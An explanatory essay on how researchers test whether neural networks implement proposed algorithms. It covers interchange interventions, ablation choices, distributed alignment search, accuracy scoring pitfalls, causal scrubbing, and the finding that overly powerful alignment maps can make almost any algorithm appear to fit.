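A network trained on hierarchical equality might store "left pair equal", or it could keep a copy of x₁ and do all the comparing later. Both algorithms give the right answer on every input, so only certain interventions can tell them apart.

Suppose the base input is (a, a, b, c), with b and c unequal. The left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is False. We then choose a source input that begins with (d, d), where d differs from a, and copy over whatever the network is supposed to have stored.

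If the network stores "left pair equal", the value copied from the source is True, which is the same as the base's value, so the answer stays False. If the network stores x₁, the copied value is d. The later steps then compare d with the base's second object, a, which is different. Now neither pair matches, so the answer changes to True.

Other sources are less useful. In this table a, d and e are all different, and the base is always (a, a, b, c).

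| Source begins with | Prediction if "left pair equal" is stored | Prediction if x₁ is stored |
|---|---|---|
| (d, d) | False | True |
| (a, e) | True | False |
| (d, e) | True | True |
| (a, a) | False | False |

An experimenter who used only sources like those in the last two rows could run thousands of tests and learn nothing about which algorithm is right. After the intervention, the first algorithm's prediction depends on whether the source's first object equals the source's second object, while the other's depends on whether the source's first object equals the *base's* second object. The predictions differ when exactly one of these equalities holds, regardless of the rest of the source.

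The 2021 precaution of concentrating on interventions that change the output would remove one of the two informative rows here, because the (d, d) source does not change the output of a network that really stores "left pair equal". The (a, e) source would remain, but only if the test set contains sources that share an object with the base.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) trained a three-layer network on this task, with random lists of numbers as objects, and tested the rival algorithms on it. A source almost never shares such an object with the base by chance, so if half the sources have an equal left pair, the two algorithms give different outputs on exactly half of the tests. A network that stores "left pair equal" perfectly would still match the x₁ algorithm on the other half.

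A score of 50% for the x₁ algorithm would therefore not be evidence that the network partly uses a copy of x₁. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment and got about 50% for this algorithm with every type of alignment map they tried. They suspect that their most flexible map was not flexible enough, because the first object seems recoverable from the activations. They may be right, but a network that computes the left equality early and uses only the result would produce the same score.

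Both papers also tested the algorithm that stores the two equalities separately. Any network that implements this algorithm also implements the simpler "left pair equal" model, because one can ignore the variable for the right pair, so the two are not rivals in the same sense. To test the additional variable, the experimenter can take the left value from one source input and the right value from another. If the network stores both values, the base input should then have no influence on the answer.

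The choice of base and source also matters for patchworks. A network might keep the carry in one group of neurons for small sums and in another for large ones. Since τ may merge several groups into one variable, the causal model with a single carry could pass every test where base and source are both small or both large. Copying from a large sum into a small one is more revealing, because if the later layers use only the first group when the sum is small, the copied carry will have no effect and the answer will be wrong.

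### When the match is only approximate

The equation for causal abstraction must hold exactly, but for a large trained network it will almost always fail somewhere, so researchers measure how far it is from holding. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction requires choosing a measure of similarity between the two sides of the equation, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results in one number.

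They illustrate it with addition. The detailed model adds whole numbers, and the simple model adds only multiples of ten. They compare the two by rounding every number down to the nearest ten. For 27 + 64, the detailed model gives 91, which rounds to 90, but the simple model adds 20 and 60 and gets 80. The simple model is wrong by ten whenever the ones digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, so the average error is 4.5.

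Other choices of measure or test inputs give quite different impressions of the same model. The simple model agrees exactly with the detailed model 55% of the time. Its largest error is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance, as Geiger and colleagues describe it. If the test contains only sums without a carry, the error is zero, and the simple model looks perfect even though it has no carry variable.

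Interchange intervention accuracy, the score that most experiments report, is a special case in which each test counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the score is the average. The average can't show whether the failures are scattered or all belong to one kind of input, which someone looking for a patchwork needs to know. It can also be high for a wrong hypothesis. If only 10% of the tests distinguish two algorithms and the network implements one of them exactly, the other will still score 90%.

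### Discovering a model that nobody proposed

All of this depends on someone being able to write down the simple model. That is easy for two-digit addition but much harder for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because no one has an algorithm to propose. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the simple model from measurements of the detailed system.

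In the assumed causal model, the low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. If each of three neurons influences each of three others, drawing this directly takes nine arrows. Putting a factor in the middle reduces this to six, three going in and three coming out, and the factor summarises everything the first group contributes to the second. The carry when adding numbers would be a natural example, with neurons for the ones digits on one side and neurons for the tens digit on the other.

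In general, let *A* be a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, where *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if variable *i* directly influences variable *j* and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that *A* can be built from two narrower tables, *Q* and *R*, each with one column for each of *m* factors, where *m* is smaller than *n*. *Q*ᵢₖ is 1 if variable *i* feeds factor *k*, and *R*ⱼₖ is 1 if factor *k* feeds variable *j*. Then *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 exactly when some factor *k* has both *Q*ᵢₖ = 1 and *R*ⱼₖ = 1.

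Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this form, the causal model over its factors is an abstraction of the system, in a sense that Beckers and Halpern defined and that doesn't depend on a particular choice of probabilities. Several sets of factors could produce the same table, but the factors are unique under an anchor assumption. Roughly, each factor must have some variables that influence no other factor, and some that no other factor influences. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are. Under further conditions, the researcher can recover the whole simple model, up to trivial changes such as renaming its variables.

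The learning algorithm comes from earlier work on discovering causal graphs, but the proof that its factors form an abstraction is new. Several previous methods needed data from both the detailed and the simple model, so they can't be used when the simple model is unknown. Another method didn't need such data but worked only for linear systems in which each low-level variable belongs to a single factor, whereas Saulus and colleagues allow a neuron to belong to several.

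The proofs depend heavily on the assumed form, and it is unclear how closely trained networks fit it. In an ordinary fully connected layer, nearly every neuron influences every neuron in the next layer at least slightly. Taken literally, that table of influences needs only one factor, which would have to represent everything the layer computes and so would explain nothing. The method can only find something like a carry if the learning procedure discards weak influences and keeps the ones that matter. Saulus and colleagues checked the theory on simulated systems whose correct abstraction they knew. They also applied the method to a network trained on arithmetic, but assessed the learned abstractions only qualitatively. A factor that looks like a carry in such an analysis is a good candidate for the left-hand side of the table of rival predictions, but the experimenter still has to intervene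 on it.

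## Intervening inside the network and scoring the result

To test whether a network uses a carry, an experimenter can overwrite some of its activations while it processes 27 + 64 and see how the answer changes. Researchers call this activation patching. It is an interchange intervention if the new values come from a run on a second input, the source, and an ablation if the aim is only to remove the information in the old values. The experimenter has to choose which activations to overwrite, what to put there and how to score the answer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that researchers often leave such choices implicit, even though the results depend on them.

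### Where to intervene

A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token and updates it at every layer. Overwriting the whole list for one token at one layer shows whether anything the answer depends on passes through that point, but it doesn't show what. For example, if a network is solving 27 + 64, replacing the last token's list near the final layer with the values from a run on 18 + 11 will probably change the answer from 91 to 29, but this only shows that the network has computed the answer by then.

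Intervening on a single neuron has the opposite problem. In the rotated two-neuron network described earlier, overwriting one neuron mixes up the inputs, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent them separately.

A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. Changing activations only along those directions can separate variables that share the same neurons. But researchers have to find the right directions among infinitely many, and a search that broad can also find directions that have the right effect for the wrong reason.

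A site can also look inert because of the input. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) added steering vectors for 50 concepts to the activations of four language models. A vector's effect depended on how sensitive the output was to it in that context, how much probability the model already gave to words for the concept, and whether the vector pointed the right way for that context. Low sensitivity reduced the effect by 84%, and low initial probability for the concept's words reduced it by 95%. These figures are for adding a vector and may not apply to swaps, but it still seems wise to test a site on many inputs before calling it inert.

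An influential site in a network isn't necessarily the best place to edit. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Hase and colleagues, who found that the layer where patching located a fact in a language model did not predict which layer was best to edit.

### What to put there

Suppose a network stores the carry in one neuron, with the value 5 when there is a carry and 3 when there isn't, and the later layers add a carry whenever the value is above 4.

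Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. The later layers then never add a carry, so the 45% of random sums that need one come out wrong. But if the network had used 3 for a carry and 5 for no carry, zeroing the neuron would have added a carry to every sum and made the other 55% wrong. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network, so it doesn't necessarily mean "no information". The study therefore repeated its main experiments with mean values in place of zeros.

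Mean ablation replaces the neuron's value with its average over many inputs, here 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 3 = 3.9. No sum produces this value, and the later layers treat it as "no carry". Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on a randomly drawn sum, so the answer is wrong when only one of the drawn sum and the base carries, which happens 49.5% of the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real activations.

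Both methods remove only what varies between inputs. If a second neuron had the same value on every addition prompt and made the later layers add, zeroing it would ruin the answer, but mean and resample ablation would leave the neuron unchanged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage, because it isolates the task from general processing that every prompt needs. But a neuron the network can't do without may then look unimportant. If the experimenter also drew replacement values from subtraction prompts, the same neuron would look important.

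One can also add random noise to the network's representation of the input, although this can push the activations far outside their normal range. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that reduces performance the least. In the example, that could be any value below 4, which leaves 45% of sums wrong. This result shows how well the network can do without information about whether there is a carry.

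These ablations can show that the neuron matters, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show that it holds the carry. An interchange intervention can, because it tests for a particular wrong answer. If the neuron's value is copied from a run on 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer to 27 + 64 should change from 91 to 81.

The choice of value also affects which components a search finds. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare ways of finding the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". They measured how far circuits of various sizes were from behaving like the full network, with 0 as the best score. The same search method scored 0.03 with values from source inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants, while random circuits scored 0.75. They acknowledge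 that this comparison favours source values, because the evaluation also used them.

They also found that patching connections one at a time can be a poor guide. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 (lower is better) but 0.49 on a Qwen model, where a faster approximation scored 0.01. This may be because they had to use fewer examples for the slower method, or because the effect of removing one connection doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

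### Which run to patch, and how to measure the change

Suppose two components each hold a copy of the carry and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either copy from a sum that has a carry doesn't change the answer, so neither component looks important. Inserting one copy into a sum that has no carry does change the answer. If the later layers need both copies to agree before they add a carry, removing one changes the answer and inserting one doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring behaviour tests whether activations are sufficient, and disrupting it tests whether they are necessary. Anyone who suspects a patchwork should do both, since a patchwork may well contain such duplicates.

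The apparent effect of a patch also depends on how we measure it. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit for 91 starts 6 points above the logit for 81, and a patch reduces the lead to 1. The network still answers 91, so accuracy doesn't change. A second patch that reduces the lead from 1 to −1 changes it by less, but the network now answers 81. Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. Counting only these two answers, the first patch lowers the probability of 91 from 99.8% to 73%, while the second, smaller change lowers it from 73% to 27%. The guide recommends including at least one measure that is roughly proportional to the logits.

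### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds a subspace by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced it to replace a brute-force search through groups of neurons. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a site in the network and a number *k* of coordinates for the variable.
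2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at the site, *h*_b and *h*_s.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*, which describes the same activations in new coordinates.
4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate back by multiplying by *R*⁻¹, and let the network finish.
6. Swap the variable in the causal model and compare the two outputs.
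7. Adjust *R* to reduce the disagreement, and repeat with other pairs.

If *P* is the operation that keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero, steps 3 to 5 replace the base's activations with

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹( *P R h*_s + (*I* − *P*) *R h*_b ).

Training changes only *R*, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an additional block for activity that the causal model treats as irrelevant.

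A network like the rotated one described earlier, but turned the other way, computes "X₁ and X₂" with two neurons. It outputs True if their activations add up to more than 1.8. The activations are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). Copying X₁ from the source should change the output to True. If the experimenter copies only the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs False. If the experimenter first rotates both pairs of activations by 20°, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the network outputs True.

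DAS has to learn the 20° angle from its errors. Training on this pair alone would favor the wrong angle, since a rotation of 30° would raise the sum even further, to 1.94. The 30° rotation fails when we copy X₁ from (1, 0) into (1, 1). X₁ is 1 in both, so the answer should stay True, but the sum falls to 1.64 and the network outputs False. Training therefore needs swaps that should preserve the answer as well as swaps that should change it.

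*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a related problem with the usual training loss, cross-entropy. This loss reaches zero only if the network gives the predicted answer with complete certainty, which is more certainty than swapping its whole state at that site would produce. The loss can therefore keep falling as the trained effect grows larger than the network's own. Accuracy may not reveal the excess, because it can't rise once every answer is right. A variant by Bao and colleagues trains the swap to match the probabilities that the network gives on the source input. This target is less extreme, but training toward it can still change the output at a site where the network itself produces no effect.

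The experimenter also has to choose *k*. Too few coordinates may miss part of the variable, and too many may include other information. DAS requires a manual search over values of *k*, whereas Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns *k* during training. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to use.

### The first results

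*Finding Alignments* first tested DAS on the hierarchical equality network. For the causal model that stores both equalities, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best result from a brute-force search through groups of neurons was 0.60, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. In the third layer, DAS reached only 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons by that layer. These scores may overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation and each is the best of three runs.

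The same study shows how a perfect score can mislead. The researchers took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "he is in a car" follows from "he is in a taxi". DAS found a subspace that scored 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". To test whether this subspace split into smaller parts, the researchers trained a second rotation inside it and found a part that held only the identity of a word, which scored up to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing the two words side by side at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. The corresponding test in the equality network scored about 0.51, so the subspace there did seem to hold the relation itself.

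### Reading an interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

Consider 1,000 swaps on a task with two possible answers, where the causal model predicts that 500 swaps will change the answer and 500 won't.

| What the site does | Right when the answer should change | Right when it should stay | IIA |
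|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |
| Flips every answer | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 50% |
| Misses half the changes | 250 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 75% |
| Disturbs half the other answers | 500 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 75% |
| Nearly matches the causal model | 460 of 500 | 490 of 500 | 95% |

A site that does nothing gets the same score as one that flips everything. The two sites at 75% also need different follow-up. The one that misses half the changes may hold the carry only for small sums, as in a patchwork. The one that changes other answers probably carries extra information. Researchers should report the two groups separately, and ideally also break down the failures by kind of input.

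The total also depends on the share of swaps that should change the answer. If only 100 of the 1,000 swaps should change it, an inert site scores 90%. The site in the last row, with the same accuracy in each group, would score 97.4%, so its lead over an inert site would shrink from 45 points to about 7.

An IIA score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for a random subspace of the same size or for a network with random weights. *Finding Alignments* tested random networks on the hierarchical equality task. DAS couldn't raise the score above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

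A high score may also reflect an easy choice of variable. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrained GPT-2 on completing sentences about Anna and Tom, to concentrate the behaviour in fewer components. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. For the heads that copy the chosen name to the output, swaps scored 0.995 in both the retrained circuit and the original model, and 0.985 in a comparison circuit. Almost any working version would pass this test. Swapping an earlier variable, which suppresses the name that occurs twice, separated the two circuits better, with scores in one run of 0.965 for the retrained circuit and 0.845 for the comparison circuit.

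### What the score leaves out

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) object that IIA uses only the causal model's output after the swap, not its other variables, its rules or its graph. Researchers write out a full algorithm, but any other algorithm that predicted the same outputs would get the same score.

They turned this objection into a method. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter lists the possible answer labels and states that a swap should move the base's answer to the position of the source's answer. The method learns a subspace from this rule and from the network's own answers, without an algorithm for finding the correct option. With the same data and training budget, it performed about as well as DAS. This suggests that the rest of the causal model adds little to DAS's performance, at least on tasks like these.

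The causal model is still useful despite this objection, because an experimenter can derive predictions for several variables from it and test them together, as with the rival algorithms for hierarchical equality. But a perfect score for one variable doesn't confirm the whole causal model.

A researcher writing as Erik on the Alignment Forum gives the extreme example of a network that always produces the same output. A causal model with that same constant output scores 100% whatever variables it contains. Testing one site at a time can also miss errors. Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no result five times and outputs the majority. Overwriting one copy never changes the output, so a causal model that gives each copy a different role can pass every single-site test, as long as changing any one of its variables doesn't change its output either. Overwriting several copies at once would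 reveal the error. Erik notes that an IIA of 100% does imply a valid abstraction for a causal model reduced to one intermediate variable, but not for a model with several.

An explanation of a network should also account for its mistakes, and using correct answers as the target can obscure them. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions, of which their network answered about 80% correctly. They trained one subspace on the official answers and another on the network's own probabilities. On 111 test pairs where the network had got the source question wrong, the swapped base gave the network's own answer to the source 72.1% of the time with the first subspace and 85.9% with the second. The first still scored slightly higher on the benchmark, 71.45% against 70.03%, because the benchmark rewards correct answers.

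### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, which also tests a hypothesis with activations from real inputs. It uses only sources that the hypothesis treats as equivalent to the base, and checks that the network's output stays the same. With an interchange intervention, researchers can use any source; they make the same swap in the causal model and check that its output agrees with the network's.

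Suppose the hypothesis is that a site holds only the carry. Scrubbing may replace its activations on 27 + 64 with those from 38 + 25, because both sums have a carry, and the answer should remain 91. An interchange intervention can also use 18 + 11, which has no carry, and then the answer should become 81. Unlike an interchange intervention, scrubbing also resamples the components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. It works backwards from the output and chooses replacement inputs for each part of the hypothesis in turn.

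Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can give different results for the same hypothesis. Suppose the site holds only the carry, but the hypothesis is that it holds both numbers in full. Scrubbing can then use only sources with the same two numbers, so it changes nothing that matters and accepts the hypothesis. An interchange intervention with 18 + 11 as the source rejects it, because the hypothesis predicts 29 and the network outputs 81. Erik makes the same point with an explanation that stores the entire input at every step, which causal scrubbing always accepts.

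Scrubbing can also be the stricter test. If two later components read the carry, an ordinary swap changes it for both. Scrubbing treats the two paths as separate copies, and can give one component activations from 38 + 25 and the other activations from 59 + 33. Both sums have a carry, so the answer should not change. If it does, the site probably holds something else that must match across the two components. However, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

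Causal scrubbing usually compares average performance before and after the replacements, which allows errors to cancel. If the replacements turn 10% of the answers from right to wrong and correct another 10%, average accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. The method doesn't require averaging, so an experimenter can detect these changes by comparing individual outputs.

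### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found

Until 2025, researchers mostly chose their own tasks and measures when testing methods for finding circuits or variables inside a network. Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark to compare these methods on the same networks and the same pairs of inputs, with one part for circuits and another for variables.

The pairs in the second part separate variables that are easy to confuse. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with options labeled A, B, C and D, with B correct, and the source has options labeled W, X, Y and Z, with Z correct. Swapping the position of the correct answer should change the network's output to D, the fourth label in the base. Swapping the answer label should change the output to Z. For facts about cities, half the base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped and half ask about another. Changing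 a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language.

The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Muratore and Mathis added the random subspaces later.

| Method | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | not in the table of baselines |
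| Whole list of activations | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) |

DAS did best overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since it was the only method that could use the causal model's predictions to build its features, while the others could only select from existing ones. A more informative result is that the features found by sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for locating known variables, although many researchers had hoped they would be better units. Sparse autoencoders re-describe activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

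A method's score at its best layer can make it look better than it is. Swapping the whole list of activations reached 100% for the answer label in some layers, for the same reason that it turns 91 into 29 near the end of a network that adds. It did badly on cities because it changes all the attributes together, and half the prompts require the answer to stay the same. All the methods did poorly on the carry. The benchmark also drops every example on which the network answered the base or a source incorrectly, so we can learn little from its scores about how networks fail.

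Muratore and Mathis's method scored higher than the published DAS results in several columns, including 80% on average for the position in science questions. Those gains came partly from more data and more training, and the two methods performed about equally when both were matched. On the facts about cities, their method did worse than DAS.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that produced the largest later gains. The only team to enter the part on variables added non-linear functions to DAS, and the average score in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent. The simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one on these facts, but it brought no improvement on the carry. Arad and colleagues call for more controls before anyone concludes that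 the network contains these variables, because a flexible enough alignment map could learn to compute a variable itself.

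## Why too many explanations can pass the test

DAS trains the alignment map until the swaps produce the answers the causal model predicts. A powerful enough map can learn to compute those answers itself and write them into the network, and then a high score is weak evidence about the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit where even a simple map does this. The circuit solves the hierarchical equality task with two internal units. The first records whether the left pair matches. The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Nothing else in the circuit uses the first unit, so overwriting it never changes the output. No unit records whether the right pair matches.

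We can still redescribe these two units as "left pair equal" and "right pair equal". The answer is True when the two equalities agree, so the right pair is equal exactly when the left unit and the answer unit hold the same value. This redescription is invertible, so it counts as an alignment map. Suppose the base input has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, so the left unit holds True and the answer unit holds False. An experimenter translates these values into "left equal, right unequal", changes the left value to "unequal" and translates back. Neither pair is equal in the edited description, so the reverse translation puts True into the answer unit. The circuit then outputs True, as the two-equality algorithm predicts, but it only copies the answer that the translation computed.

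### Any algorithm can fit almost any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, something similar is possible for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. Some alignment map makes the algorithm an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network, which is the kind of abstraction that most experiments test for. Every interchange intervention then gives the predicted result, so the IIA is 100%.

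The theorem applies even to absurd algorithms. Suppose an algorithm computes *a* + *b* by first storing 1 if *a* is prime and 0 otherwise. It then adds *a* and *b*, subtracts 1 if *a* is prime, and adds the stored number. The last two steps cancel out, so it always adds correctly. But if we set the stored number to 1 while it works on 27 + 64, it returns 92 instead of 91, because 27 isn't prime and the algorithm therefore doesn't subtract 1. By the theorem, there is a map under which a network that can add also returns 92 after the matching swap, but nobody would conclude from this that the network checks for primes.

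The proof relies on there being far more possible activation patterns than inputs. We could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the real numbers or all the patterns a layer could hold. To simplify the argument, suppose a layer of an adding network has two coordinates after the map, one for the carry and one for everything else.

1. The map gives every sum its own code and puts the whole code in both coordinates. The activations on 27 + 64 become (0.2764, 0.2764), and those on 18 + 11 become (0.1811, 0.1811). Each coordinate now identifies the entire sum, so the first one certainly determines whether there is a carry.
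2. The experimenter copies the first coordinate from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which gives (0.1811, 0.2764). No sum produces this pair.
3. Since no sum produces it, we are free to choose which activations the reverse map turns it into. The pair identifies both sums, so we can work out that the algorithm predicts 81. We therefore choose activations that make the network output 81, such as a pattern very close to the one for 40 + 41.

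A small enough change to a network's activations doesn't change its answer, so there are infinitely many suitable patterns near the one for 40 + 41. Each mixed pair can have its own pattern, which keeps the map invertible. The full proof goes through the network layer by layer, so it also covers interventions on several variables at once.

A map built like this is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of base and source. Whoever builds it has to run the algorithm to fill in each entry.

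### What the proof assumes

The five assumptions are fairly mild:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never completely loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation pattern that produces it. Language models can break this rule, because some tokens may be impossible for them to predict, but this seems to be rare.
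- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, in an order that matches the algorithm, and every layer needs at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption would fail if a layer kept only the sum and discarded the two numbers, because no map could then recover whether the first number was prime. But networks rarely discard anything completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1, if we treat its activations as infinitely precise. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small network trained on hierarchical equality and found no two with the same activations.

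Some of the remaining differences were tiny, though. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The network had kept only a faint trace of the objects' identities. The map in the proof can use any such trace because it can magnify it as much as necessary. A rotation can't do this because it preserves all distances, which is one reason the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DAS.

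### Maps that learn the task themselves

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and assigns a group of them to each variable. The second is the rotation used in DAS. The third is a reversible network, which splits the activations into two halves, *x* and *y*, and computes

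*x*′ = *x* + *F*(*y*), then *y*′ = *y* + *G*(*x*′),

where *F* and *G* are small trained networks. Subtracting *G*(*x*′) from *y*′ recovers *y*, and subtracting *F*(*y*) from *x*′ then recovers *x*. The map is invertible however complicated *F* and *G* are, and researchers can make it more powerful by stacking more of these layers.

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the IIA for the two-equality algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer reversible map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The fall had looked like evidence that the network combines the two comparisons before the third layer, but that evidence disappears with the more powerful map.

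They then applied the most complex map to the same kind of network before any training, when it could not yet have learned to compare the pairs. The IIA was over 80%, on a task where guessing would give about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences like those in the examples about Anna and Tom. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Models with 160 and 410 million weights learned this task, but models with 31 and 70 million did not. Using a reversible map of eight layers, Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They could also align it with the two trained models that never learned the task, though less well than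 with the untrained versions of those two models.

When the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, because the map translates the activations and then translates them straight back. The untrained model therefore gives its ordinary answer, which is presumably no better than a guess between the two names. The model reaches perfect scores only when the swap changes the activations, so the ability must come from the map. The map's training history also suggests this: in the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, much as a network's error does when it groks a task.

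The power the map needed did change during training of the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

| Alignment map | When the IIA was near perfect |
|---|---|
| Reversible, eight layers | At every stage, including before training |
| Reversible, four layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, one or two layers | Only later in training |
| Rotation | Only in the fully trained model |

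The score in the first row was as high before training as after it, so it isn't evidence of what the model learned. In the last row, the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as we would expect if training built a variable that we can find with a rotation.

### Does the map have to work on new inputs?

One objection is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

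Their failed attempt to align the equality network with the *x*₁ algorithm, which copies the first object, shows the problem. A reversible map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those same swaps because it could memorise them. With 1,280,000 training swaps, it couldn't find a general rule and never got above 55%, even on the swaps it was trained on. In another experiment, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences with different names.

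So testing on new inputs catches some bad maps, but not all of them. The map for the untrained equality network scored over 80% on new swaps. The objects in that task are random lists of numbers, so the ones in the new swaps were almost certainly not in the map's training data. The map had learned something general about comparing objects, even though the network had not.

Geiger and colleagues develop a philosophical version of the generalisation reply. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that a definition of computation is trivial if an object implements a computation whenever we can map its states to the computation's states, because almost anything then implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the causal relations among the object's parts must also match those in the computation. The theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's argument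 because its maps satisfy this causal requirement and still leave the definition trivial.

Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion. They say the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since anyone who had the map could control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that implementation in this sense need not be a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, rather than explain what it does on a fixed list of inputs.

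Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces either both match or both differ. If the child really uses the two-equality algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, because the arrows only have to feed into the same internal variable that the faces did. A lookup table made for shapes and faces has no entry for arrows, so it gives us no reason to expect the child to succeed with them.

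This seems like the right standard for anyone who wants to rely on a regularity, and there is some evidence that real variables meet it. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and found that this helped predict how language models would perform on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in an unfamiliar currency.

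However, if we accept this reply and put no limit on the map, "this network implements this algorithm" is true of almost every network and every algorithm for its task, so that finding alone is uninformative. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the strange maps are very hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true of the *x*₁ algorithm, but the same kind of map easily aligned the two-equality algorithm with every layer of the trained network, and the sentence algorithm with untrained language models.

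Generalisation also doesn't show whether the structure is in the network or in the map. A map that has learned to compare any two objects will work on arrows as well as on faces, provided the network's activations distinguish up from down. Success on new inputs shows only that the network and the map together follow the algorithm. To conclude that the network itself follows it, we need some reason to think that the map is too weak to implement the algorithm alone.

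### Can we insist on linear maps?

The most common way to keep the map weak is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true, which says that networks encode a concept such as the carry in a linear subspace of their activations, spanned by one or a few directions. A rotation can then find the concept without computing anything complicated.

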